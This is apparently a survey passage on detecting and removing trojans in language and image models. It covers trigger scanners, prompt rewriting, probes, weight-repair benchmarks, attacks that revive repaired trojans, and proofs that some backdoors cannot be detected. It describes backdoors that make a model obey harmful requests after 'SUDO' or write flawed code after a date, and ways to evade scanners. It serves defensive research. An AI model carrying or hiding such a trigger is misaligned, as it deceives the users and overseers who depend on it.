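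*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT, which detects trojaned models by searching for the output the attacker trained them to produce. The defender takes a set of ordinary prompts, adds the same first answer token to each, and checks how the model continues. The defender repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. After "Visit", a clean model might write "Rome in spring" for one prompt and "your doctor" for another. If the attacker trained the model to answer "Visit this page to claim your prize", the trojaned model tends to complete that sentence after every prompt, even without the trigger.

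On 153 models with six types of attack, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for other methods. Reese and colleagues report that the triggers included single words, phrases, and pairs of sentences that worked only together. BAIT flags a trojan when its score exceeds 0.9, but the AUROC doesn't measure how many clean models would exceed that threshold.

BAIT depends on the trigger producing the same output each time. *bi-GRPO* (2025) planted the trigger "SUDO", which made a model comply with harmful requests. The model's answers differed from request to request, and BAIT classified it as clean.

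Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, instead exploit the tendency of trojaned models to memorise their poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. The defender gives the model only the markers that normally frame a conversation and collects what it writes, which often includes fragments of the poisoned examples.
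2. The defender extracts suspicious strings from these fragments.
3. The defender inserts each string into prompts and scores it by whether the output becomes less varied and whether the model attends to the string almost independently of the rest of the prompt.
4. The defender ranks the strings by their scores.

The scanner needs the model's weights but no gradients. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models trojaned to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. For six models that wrote insecure code, whose output varies, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all cases.

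The search for a trigger is easier when partial matches also work. Microsoft found that a trigger consisting of the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars could still work when cut off after "DEPLO". *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words activated planted trojans and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. But the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly ignored similar-looking triggers. Their fine-tuning data included as many harmful requests without the trigger as with it, and each request without it was followed by a refusal. This may have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. An attacker could add near-misses to the training data for the same purpose.

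### Flagging and rewriting prompts

A defender who has found no trigger can still check each prompt. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, in which the defender prompts the model to reason about its answer and treats a conflict between the reasoning and the answer as a sign of a trojan. If the model reasons that a review is scathing but answers "positive", the defender would reject the input. The method needs neither weights nor training data. However, clean models also contradict themselves sometimes, and an open-ended answer may contain nothing for the reasoning to contradict.

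A defender who has the model's weights can look for the trigger's effect on the model's internal values. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to continue English prompts in French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens, then broke their internal values into simpler features. Some features separated triggered prompts from control prompts with near-perfect F1 scores, meaning few missed triggers or false alarms. But some of the features that recognised the trigger did not control the change of language, so switching off a feature that detects the trigger may not stop the trojan.

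How well a detector works may depend on what it compares prompts with. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger made harmful requests look like harmless ones in the model's internal representations, so a detector that flags anything unlike an ordinary prompt could miss these requests.

Rewriting a prompt can remove a trigger without identifying it. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) describes two versions of this defence. In the first, back-translation, the defender translates a prompt from English into Chinese and back. "Please cf summarise this letter" might return as "Please summarise this letter", and an unusual sentence structure might also disappear. In the second, the defender compares the model's responses to the original and rewritten prompts and flags the prompt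 if they differ too much in meaning. The paper used both as baselines for finding poisoned training examples, so its results don't show how often they would raise false alarms on a live service. A slight change of wording can also alter a clean model's response, particularly when the task is open-ended.

### When the trigger is an ordinary fact

A good translation preserves a prompt's meaning, so it also preserves a trigger that depends on that meaning. Suppose a vendor trains a coding assistant to write secure code until the end of 2026 and code with a hidden flaw from 2027 on. The company using the assistant includes the current date in every prompt. The date is neither rare nor out of place, so ONION would not delete it. From 1 January 2027, every prompt contains the trigger without the attacker sending anything. A perfect detector would then reject every prompt, and the company could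 no longer use the assistant.

Two studies have tested triggers that are similarly hard to see. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a trigger defined by meaning, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. To test the premise behind Microsoft's scanner, the trojaned model was made to write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the trojan. The study's own scoring method ranked that text second, between two number-like strings that were essentially noise. The text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the trojan because it lacks the obsessive tone. The method therefore found the trigger's topic but not the trigger itself, though a person reading the highest-ranked texts might investigate further.

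*MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger. One model misbehaved whenever a prompt was at least 90 tokens long, regardless of its content. BAIT flagged neither the trojaned models nor their clean counterparts. A version of STRIP mixed each prompt with unrelated text and measured the entropy of the first token in the answer. It exposed the trojan only when the added text happened to push the mixtures reliably past 90 tokens, which activated the trigger. For prompts of 25 to 34 tokens, the entropy was close to that of a clean model.

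A defender can change such a property deliberately. For the coding assistant, the company could run the same 100 programming tasks with the year set to 2026 and then to 2027, and check the code for flaws. If 5 programs were flawed with the first year and 30 with the second, the company would have good reason to suspect the date. This test doesn't require access to the weights, and it can work even if the trigger contains no unusual words. But the company has to think of testing the date, and it needs a reliable way to recognise the flaw. If the trojan also required the name of a particular customer, trying 20 years with 1,000 names would take 20,000 combinations, or two million programs at 100 tasks each.

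Most programming tasks don't depend on today's date, so the company could also leave it out or always give a date from the period it has tested. The trojan would then stay inactive unless the real date appeared elsewhere, for example in a log file that the user pastes into the prompt. This is input purification applied to meaning, and it works only for facts the task doesn't need. It can't remove a trigger that is the subject of the request without removing the request too.

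Access to the model's internal values helps more here, because a trojan has to change the computation even if its trigger looks ordinary. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests of linear probes (simple classifiers that read these values) on models in which researchers had planted trojans. The probes predicted misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, even when built from general pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger. That makes probes promising for triggers such as dates, but the result comes from controlled models, and an attacker who controls training could try to hide the signal that the probe reads. A customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't use a probe and has to rely on changing or withholding facts in the prompt and comparing the answers.

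## Repairing the weights, and how the two approaches compare

A company that holds a model's weights can also repair them, ideally without affecting anything but the trojan. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so every method must assume something about how the trojan differs from the network's ordinary abilities. Most tests use image classifiers and give the defender a set of clean images 5% the size of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

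### How the main methods work

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, in which the defender continues training the network on clean images to try to remove its response to the trigger. However, clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly penalize that response. If the neurons that respond to the trigger stay inactive on clean images, the extra training hardly changes them.

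Fine-pruning, from 2018, removes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes the remaining network. As *TimeGuard* (2026) describes it, the defender ranks neurons by their average activation on clean data and removes the least active ones until the error on clean data rises by more than a set amount. If three neurons average 0.02, 0.6 and 1.3 on clean road signs, the defender removes the one averaging 0.02 first. The method fails if the trojan uses neurons that the network also needs to classify clean signs.

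Neural attention distillation (NAD), from 2021, uses two copies of the network. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean images. The defender then trains the other copy, the student, on the same images, with a penalty for differences between the two copies' attention maps, which show how strongly each part of an image activates a layer. This can only help if fine-tuning has already removed most of the trojan from the teacher.

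Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones. It assumes that a small change to a trojan neuron can set it off even without the trigger. The defender searches for the small changes to neurons that most increase the error on clean images, and learns a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron to limit that increase. The defender then removes the neurons with low numbers. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) uses ANP without fine-tuning afterwards, so the network doesn't recover any accuracy lost in pruning.

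I-BAU, a form of adversarial unlearning, combines a search of the input space with retraining. The defender looks for weights w that solve

min over w, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of Σ ℓ(f_w(x + δ), y),

where the sum runs over clean images x with labels y, and δ is one small change added to all of them. In each round, the defender finds a harmful δ and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed images correctly. The search resembles the one in Neural Cleanse, but it doesn't need a target label. It assumes that a small change that fools the network on many images is close to the trigger.

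Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, work on the last list of values before the network picks a label. A trigger changes this list, and a defender who knew the change could add it to clean images' lists and train the network to give the correct labels anyway. The defender has no triggered images, so the method estimates the change for each label k by finding the shortest list s that moves every clean image to that label:

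minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (x̂ + s) ≥ 0 for every clean image and every other label j.

Here x̂ is an image's list of values and w_k holds the last layer's weights for label k. Suppose there is only one other label, j, w_k − w_j is (3, 4), and multiplying it by the lists of three clean images gives −5, −10 and −15. The added list must contribute at least 15. The shortest such list is (1.8, 2.4), which has length 3 and contributes 3 × 1.8 + 4 × 2.4 = 15. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a false minimum, which is an advantage over searching for pixels.

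The defender computes this length for every label, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. For CIFAR-10, a score below −2.0 marks the target label. In six trojaned networks, the target label scored between −2.35 and −2.92, while the lowest score in a clean network was −1.48. As with Neural Cleanse, several target labels weaken the test. If n of ten labels have equally short lists and the rest have equally long ones, each short one scores

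−√((10 − n) / n),

which is −3 for one target label but only −2 for two, so neither would fall below the threshold. Iwahana and colleagues leave multiple target labels to future work.

### How well the repairs work

Iwahana and colleagues tested nine repairs on the same networks at a 10% poisoning rate. The table shows ResNet-18 results, averaged over six attacks except in the patch column. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network while steering it away from weights where small changes sharply increase the error. SAU is a later method based on adversarial unlearning.

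| Repair | ASR, CIFAR-10 | BA, CIFAR-10 | ASR of a patch, CIFAR-10 | ASR, German signs | BA, German signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.71% | 93.73% | 100% | 98.95% | 94.23% |
| Fine-pruning | 19.57% | 93.48% | 100% | 65.36% | 94.83% |
| ANP | 49.34% | 89.88% | 2.67% | 59.39% | 84.20% |
| FT-SAM | 2.02% | 92.86% | 2.78% | 34.09% | 94.57% |
| SAU | 1.14% | 89.96% | 1.29% | 0.09% | 92.85% |
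| Latent-change method | 2.43% | 92.24% | 10.88% | 2.39% | 93.94% |

Fine-pruning had no effect on the patch but lowered the ASR of four other triggers on CIFAR-10 to about 2% or less. The latent-change method is more consistent, though its developers overstate its lead when they call its results consistently superior. On the combined score for ASR and accuracy in their own tables, FT-SAM is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and SAU is slightly ahead on the German signs. The latent-change method leads on a larger network, ResNet-50, where it left an average ASR of 1.73%, compared with 2.59% for SAU and 6.46% for FT-SAM.

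Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) report comparable results for NAD and I-BAU in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They repaired CIFAR-10 networks with seven kinds of trojan, also using 5% clean data. The average ASR after repair was 6.80% for I-BAU and 29.04% for NAD. NAD reduced the ASR of a patch trigger and a warping trigger to below 2%, but three faint triggers that cover the whole image still worked 48% to 75% of the time.

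In the same tests, the attacks still succeeded 57.18% of the time on average after retraining with a trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse. The success rate fell below 3% for three of the seven triggers. The other four worked exactly as often as before, which suggests that the search found no trojan in those networks and the defender therefore left them unchanged.

More clean data doesn't always help. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) planted a trojan in a text retriever, the part of a search system that selects documents, then fine-tuned the retriever on 27,500 clean examples, with and without first pruning 30% of the retriever. On one set of questions, answers to triggered queries still scored 29 to 30 points lower than answers to clean ones. The paper also planted a second trojan and trained the retriever to unlearn it, which was meant to remove the original too, but only the second trojan disappeared.

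### Where the figures do not compare

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, built a common test bed with 20 attacks and 32 defences because new methods often faced only a few rivals in settings of their developers' choosing. They report 11,492 combinations of attack and defence. One of their measures, the defence effectiveness rate, combines the falls in ASR and BA:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in BA) + 1) / 2.

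If a repair lowers ASR from 100% to 2% and BA from 94% to 92%, DER is (0.98 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.98. Doing nothing scores 0.5. DER can hide differences that matter to a user. A repair that lowers ASR by 80 points without changing BA scores 0.90, and so does one that lowers ASR by 100 points and BA by 20.

In *BackdoorBench*, most defences remove a plain patch easily, but a blended trigger resists most of them on all four image datasets. However, Iwahana and colleagues found that fine-pruning left a patch fully effective, so the result depends on more than the type of attack and the defence used.

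One factor is the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues found that as the rate rises, the ASR left after fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD first climbs and then drops sharply. In one attack, a network poisoned at 5% classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly before repair, compared with 92% for a network poisoned at 10%. Training on images that a network already classifies correctly barely changes its weights, which may be why fine-tuning worked better at the higher rate. Tests at 10%, such as those of Zhu and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues, could therefore overstate how well these methods work.

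*TARE* (2026) shows how much the results of a repair can depend on the individual network and code. *BackdoorBench*'s fine-tuning left an average ASR of 1.5% on the benchmark's own networks but 36.9% on those trained for *TARE*. NAD at first cleared none of 14 networks because its teacher had been fine-tuned at a learning rate that left the trojan intact. With a better teacher, it cleared 13.

The same paper recommends applying each repair to an unpoisoned twin network as well. With NAD, the twin lost 1.64 percentage points of accuracy and the trojaned network lost 1.49, so the loss came from the retraining and not from removing the trojan. In another test, changing only the amount of clean data brought fine-pruning's reported loss to zero. The same method can therefore show different accuracy losses in two papers if the defender has different amounts of clean data in each.

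### Whether repaired models stay repaired

A low ASR shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain most of what it learned about that trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by training repaired networks for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. They used fewer than 1% as many poisoned images as the original attack, which means fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%.

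The trojans came back quickly after every practical repair in the test. ASR rose by about 82 points on average in networks repaired with ANP and by about 85 points with FST, which resets the last layer before fine-tuning. Networks that had never had a trojan kept a low ASR after the same training on a few poisoned images, so the images revived an old trojan in the repaired networks and were not enough to plant a new one.

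*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found the same weakness in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. After fine-pruning or another form of pruning, as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high ASR. A company that repairs a purchased sign classifier and later updates it with images from the web faces this risk, because an attacker needs far fewer poisoned images to restore the backdoor than to plant it.

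#### Triggers altered to suit the repaired model

An attacker who can't retrain the model can try changing the trigger. Zhu and colleagues searched for one small change that, added to the original trigger, makes a repaired network return the target label. The change could shift each pixel value by at most 5% of the full range (about 13 on the 0–255 scale). The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) for seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker who can only query the network sees its confidence scores and may use up to 10,000 queries per image.

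| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger, with access to the weights | Altered trigger, with queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

These numbers overstate how much of the trojan remains, because a small change can also fool a network that never had a trojan. With access to the weights, the same attack succeeded 85.00% of the time on a clean CIFAR-10 network and 93.92% on repaired ones. With queries only, the rates were nearly the same, at 56.98% and 59.93%. The evidence that some of the trojan remains is much stronger on TinyImageNet. There, the rates were 39.76% on clean networks and 71.04% on repaired ones with access to the weights, and 14.02% and 40.81% with queries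 only.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the neurons most affected by the trigger responded much the same before and after repair with FST, even though the original trigger had almost stopped working. Resetting the last layer probably cuts the connection between the trojan and the label without removing the trojan.

Min and colleagues designed their own altered triggers to work only on networks that had once been poisoned. They trained a generator to alter images in a way that reproduced the effect of retraining the weights, and penalised it when its images fooled a thoroughly repaired network. ASR rose by 66 points on average across five repairs and stayed low on clean networks. They call the attack query-based, but the attacker first needs a copy of the repaired network to retrain. Average ASR was 32.1% when the network had been repaired by a different method from the one the attacker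 prepared for. This figure is a better guide to the risk from a vendor who planted the trojan but doesn't know how the buyer repaired the network.

#### Proposed replies

One repair, which Min and colleagues call exact purification, did last in these tests. It fine-tunes the network on images that carry the attacker's real trigger but have the correct labels. On ResNet-18 networks with a 5% poisoning rate, it reduced the average ASR to 1.34%, and retraining on poisoned data raised this only to 2.22%.

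To see why, the researchers mixed the weights of the trojaned and repaired networks in different proportions. For most repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the trojaned network made up more than half of the mixture, which they took as a sign that the repaired weights were still close to the trojaned ones. With exact purification, the ASR stayed low until the trojaned network made up more than 80%.

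Their proposed method, path-aware minimisation (PAM), is meant to reach similarly distant weights without the real trigger, using training images that carry a trigger recovered by a search. At each step, the defender computes the correction for a network slightly back towards the trojaned one and applies it to the current network. On the same CIFAR-10 networks, the ASR was 2.24% after PAM and rose to 4.55% after retraining on poisoned data. On TinyImageNet it rose to 7.48%, and to 14.26% for one trigger that varies between images. PAM also lowered accuracy by nearly two points on CIFAR-10 and almost five on TinyImageNet.

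*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* removes the directions in LLaVA's weight space that the trojan uses. With those directions removed, the attack success rate still rose as the attacker added poisoned samples, but much more slowly.

### Repair and input defences point by point

| | Weight repair | Rejecting inputs | Altering inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
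| Access to the model | Weights that the defender may change | From labels only to full weights | From answers only to gradients |
| Clean data | Usually 5% of the training set in tests | From none to several images per class | From none to thousands of images |
| Cost | Once, before use | For every input | For every input |
| What stays in the model | Often a dormant trojan | The whole trojan | The whole trojan |
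| Usual error | Lower accuracy on all inputs | Clean inputs rejected | Clean inputs damaged |
| Triggers it misses | Those that survive retraining or pruning | Those without the property it tests | Those that survive the alteration |
| Adaptive attacker | Alters the trigger or poisons later updates | Trains the network to hide the property | Picks a trigger that survives |

Most comparisons cover only one of the two approaches. Iwahana and colleagues compare repairs, while Le and colleagues compare run-time detectors. Do and colleagues, however, tested their input filters against NAD and neuron pruning, using the same five attacks and the same clean images for every method. They report that the filters were more effective than pruning, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Februus, but they don't include NAD in that list. The defender had 7,000 clean images for CIFAR-10, nearly three times as many as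 in the usual repair tests, so the result is weak evidence for how the methods would compare with only a few hundred.

The amount of computation is easier to compare. Iwahana and colleagues fine-tune for 50 epochs, which for 2,500 images means 125,000 training passes. A training pass takes about three times as much computation as a classification, so the repair takes roughly as much as classifying 375,000 images. TeCo adds up to 75 classifications per input, so it could reach that total after as few as 5,000 inputs. SCALE-UP adds five and would reach it after 75,000. A service that handles a million images a day would receive 75,000 inputs within two hours.

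The two approaches also differ in how visible their errors are. When a detector raises a false alarm, someone can inspect the rejected image or use a fallback, but a repaired network gives its wrong answers without warning. Average accuracy can hide this damage. If repair corrects the network's answers on 2% of images and makes it misclassify another 2% that it used to get right, accuracy stays the same. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* therefore separates overall accuracy from the preservation of the original network's performance.

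ASR and AUROC can't be converted into each other, but they still show which triggers each approach handles worse. In Le and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, STRIP, SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC and TED++ all did worse against a warp than against a patch. Six of the nine repairs that Iwahana and colleagues tested did worse against the patch. Fine-pruning lowered the warp's ASR to 0.79% but left the patch's at 100%, and the latent-change method left them at 0.52% and 10.88% respectively. The networks and training recipes differed, so this is only suggestive, but it is a reason for defenders to use both approaches if they can.

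Neither approach has a clear advantage against an attacker who knows the defence. An attacker who trains the network can prepare for both. After deployment, a detector is easier to change, since the defender can replace it or adjust its threshold without changing the model. A repair is more exposed if the attacker can get a copy of the repaired weights, for instance by buying a device that contains them.

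### A firm that can only query a hosted model

A firm that sends photographs of road signs to somebody else's model and gets labels back can't repair the model. It also can't use Februus, SentiNet, IBD-PSC or TED++, which require access to the network's internals. It can use SCALE-UP or TeCo, which need only labels, or STRIP if the service also returns confidence scores. It can purify a suspicious image with ZIP or TRIM to get a usable label.

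The extra queries may cost the firm money. Abbasi and colleagues also warn that triggers that depend on the input or withstand transformations can get past such tests.

Combining a detector with a purifier helps to limit the damage to clean images. Suppose the detector flags 90% of triggered images and 20% of clean ones, and purification lowers ASR from 98% to 4% but costs six points of accuracy, roughly as TRIM does on CIFAR-10. If the firm purifies only flagged images, and these respond like any others, then

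ASR = 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 4% = 13.4%

loss of accuracy = 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points.

Purifying every image would give an ASR of 4% and a loss of six points. The combination is therefore a compromise rather than an extra layer of protection. A firm that fears an attack on a few critical signs may prefer to purify everything.

### A firm with the weights and a few hundred clean images

A second firm has bought a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign and has 430 clean photographs, ten of each kind. It can use all the methods above, but they are usually tested with much more data, such as five per cent of the German sign collection, which is about 1,960 images.

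Repair can start with a check that needs no images. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) feed random lists of numbers directly into the part of the network that picks the label. Planting a trojan tends to enlarge the range of inputs that this part assigns to the target label, so the random numbers produce unusually strong responses for that label. In tests on more than 6,000 trojaned networks and 700 clean ones, the method detected 99.03% of the trojans, wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean networks and took about 13 milliseconds per network. Customers of a hosted model can't use the method because it requires bypassing the earlier layers.

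If ten in every 1,000 networks have trojans, only about one in three flagged networks would have a trojan. But these false alarms do less harm than those of a run-time detector, because the firm only repairs a network that didn't need it. In *TARE*, repairing the unpoisoned twin lowered its accuracy by 1.64 points.

The firm can then search for the trigger with FeatureRE, which used ten clean images per class on CIFAR-10, and disable the features it finds. It can also try I-BAU, SAU or the latent-change method, but should expect weaker results than those in the table. The latent-change method, for instance, computes a change that moves all the available clean images, and a change large enough for 430 images may be too small for others.

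Checking the repair is difficult too. If the firm trains on 300 photographs and keeps 130 for testing, a measured accuracy of 94% has a margin of error of about four points. Most repairs lower accuracy by less than that, so the firm could easily miss the damage.

After the repair, the firm can add a run-time detector such as IBD-PSC, which used 100 clean images in its tests, or TED++, which needs at least two per class. If the repair left an ASR of 2% and the detector missed 5% of the remaining attacks, 0.1% of attacks would succeed. This assumes that the two defenses fail independently, but a trigger unusual enough to survive the repair may also evade the detector. The firm should set the detector's threshold on the repaired network, because the repair changes the responses the detector measures.

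Combining the two approaches by adding random noise to every input of a repaired network takes little compute, but it did poorly when Zhu and colleagues tested it against altered triggers. At the highest noise level, ASR was still 57% to 75%, and accuracy on clean images had fallen to between 67% and 70%.

The most promising combination uses detection to improve the repair. Exact purification lasted because it used the real trigger, which a defender normally lacks. But every attack on a deployed model contains the trigger, so a run-time detector can capture a copy. After somebody confirms that a flagged stop sign carries a suspicious sticker, the firm can cut the sticker out, paste it onto its clean photographs and fine-tune the network with the correct labels. The firm with only query access can't do this itself, but it could send the image to the model's owner. A warp or a trigger that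 changes with every image can't be copied this way, so the firm would need many captured examples. With any of these triggers, the repair comes after at least one attack.

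## What theory says can and cannot be detected

Test results hold only for the attacks tested, and a new attack can overturn them. A proof can cover every feasible attack or defence, but only under mathematical assumptions that real trojans may not satisfy. The best-known theoretical result concerns a dishonest vendor and a buyer who inspects the finished network.

### A digital signature as the trigger

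*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a vendor can use a digital signature as a trigger. In a signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The vendor adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats part of every input as a message and the rest as its signature, and changes the classifier's answer only if the signature is valid. In a 48×48 colour image, a 512-bit signature could occupy the last bit of 512 of the 6,912 values, and everything else would be the message. Writing the signature changes each of those 512 values by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Every image needs its own signature, so no fixed pattern describes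 the trigger, and capturing one signed image doesn't help anyone make another.

A trojan is undetectable with query access if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the trojaned model from the original just by submitting inputs and reading the answers. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The signature trojan is undetectable in this sense for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Even a buyer with the weights can't feasibly find an input on which the two models differ, because that would require forging a signature, so trigger inversion fails.

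The buyer might still notice the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it in the weights. A buyer who found it could use it as a run-time detector, because checking a signature requires only the public key. Changing one bit of the message invalidates the signature, so slight noise disables the trojan unless the vendor adds an error-correcting code. The trojan is therefore a greater threat to a bank that receives loan applications as files, which is the paper's own example, than to a car that photographs road signs.

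### Trojans that the weights don't reveal

White-box undetectability is a stronger property. The buyer sees every weight and all the training data, yet no efficient algorithm can tell whether the vendor trained the model honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. In the first, each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where x is the input, and g and b are random numbers that training leaves unchanged. An honest vendor draws g from a normal distribution. A dishonest vendor draws it so that adding a secret list of numbers to the input shifts g · x by almost exactly a half, give or take a whole number. If g · x + b was 0.1, the unit's value changes from cos(36°) = 0.81 to cos(216°) = −0.81. Every unit changes sign in this way, so a network with two labels switches to the other one.

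Distinguishing these numbers from honestly generated ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that are also the basis for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The second construction uses ReLU units and relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of random data.

The vendor can follow the agreed training procedure exactly and tamper only with the random numbers. A buyer who demands proof of correct training must also supply the random numbers or verify where they came from. But the trigger for this backdoor adds the same numbers to every input, so anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to recover the trigger and reuse it.

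Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a serious weakness in the lattice-based construction. The trojan is undetectable, but it gives the vendor no special power, because someone without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than those the secret provides.

Their own construction does give the vendor such power in deep networks, provided that the first layer compresses the input with fixed random weights and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. No test can reliably distinguish the trojaned network from one without a trojan, however much computing time it uses, and the two become harder to tell apart as the first layer compresses more. However, adding the secret to an input produces a very different input with almost the same output. This might let an attacker pass off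 one image as a match for another, but it wouldn't make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Undetectability is harder to prove for ordinary trained networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model doesn't have. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks and transformers, the design behind most language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe recent work of this kind as more practical, but say it uses computational or empirical notions of undetectability, while theirs is statistical.

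These results rule out a general inspection method that would find any trojan a vendor might plant, but they don't show that every trojan is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a vendor who relied on data poisoning would probably not meet their standard, because filters such as spectral signatures can find the poisoned examples.

Retraining doesn't reliably remove an undetected trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a vendor can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent, the usual training method. Changing any single weight in the converted network doesn't affect its output, so every gradient is zero. A buyer who tried to fine-tune the network would presumably notice that it didn't change, and the theorem doesn't cover pruning.

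### What smoothing can guarantee

A buyer who can't find the trojan may still be able to weaken it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a form of randomised smoothing that averages the model's answers to noisy copies of an input instead of taking a vote. They prove that two inputs closer together than a chosen distance σ get nearly the same answer, whatever the vendor did to the model. Smoothing preserves average accuracy if the true labels and the distribution of inputs vary smoothly enough, but adding more noise lowers accuracy further.

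The guarantee is useful only against triggers much smaller than σ, and a patch is not small in this sense. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1, and the defender adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ to every pixel value. Moving the input by a distance r changes the average output by at most about 0.4r/σ. A 3×3 colour patch can move an image by up to 5.2. To limit its effect to 0.1, the defender would need

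σ = 0.4 × 5.2 / 0.1 ≈ 21,

or 21 times the full range from black to white. Nothing of the sign would remain.

With less noise, the smoothed answer can be stable but wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain that randomised smoothing assumes the model is right about most inputs near the one being classified. A malicious vendor can make the model wrong about all of those nearby inputs with no noticeable loss of average accuracy. The certified radii that Cheng and colleagues measured around triggered road signs fit this argument, since the label certified around a triggered input can be the attacker's.

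### A game about one input

The 2022 proofs about inspection do not settle whether a defender can recognise a triggered input when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this question as a game. In the game, the trigger is one complete input, and each function labels every input 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs D and an honest function f from an agreed class F.
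2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a trojaned function f* from F. It must give x* a different label from f, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender sees the function's full description, can use it to label random inputs, and must decide which pair it is.

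The attacker can't pick the trigger and must commit to f before seeing it. Without these rules, the defender might have no chance. Suppose the inputs are the 256 eight-bit strings, all equally likely, and F contains the 256 indicator functions, each of which labels one input 1 and all others 0. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, they could make f the indicator of x* and f* the indicator of some other random input. The honest and trojaned pairs would then both consist of an indicator function and a random input, so the defender could only guess.

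Under the actual rules, the attacker might choose the indicator of input 17 as f. An input is then drawn at random, say input 90. The trojaned function must label input 90 as 1, so it must be the indicator of input 90. A defender who rejects every input labeled 1 wins 255 times out of 256, losing only when input 17 is drawn.

### Why repeated votes catch the trigger

How well the defender can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that F shatters. A class of functions shatters a set if its functions can produce every possible labelling of that set. The class of indicator functions has VC dimension 1 because its functions can give any single input either label, but none of them gives two inputs the label 1.

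If the defender has unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest achievable probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". It tends to 1 exactly when ε = o(1/VC(F)), meaning that VC(F) × ε shrinks towards zero. With d for the VC dimension, their proof puts the best probability between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, as long as these are above one half.

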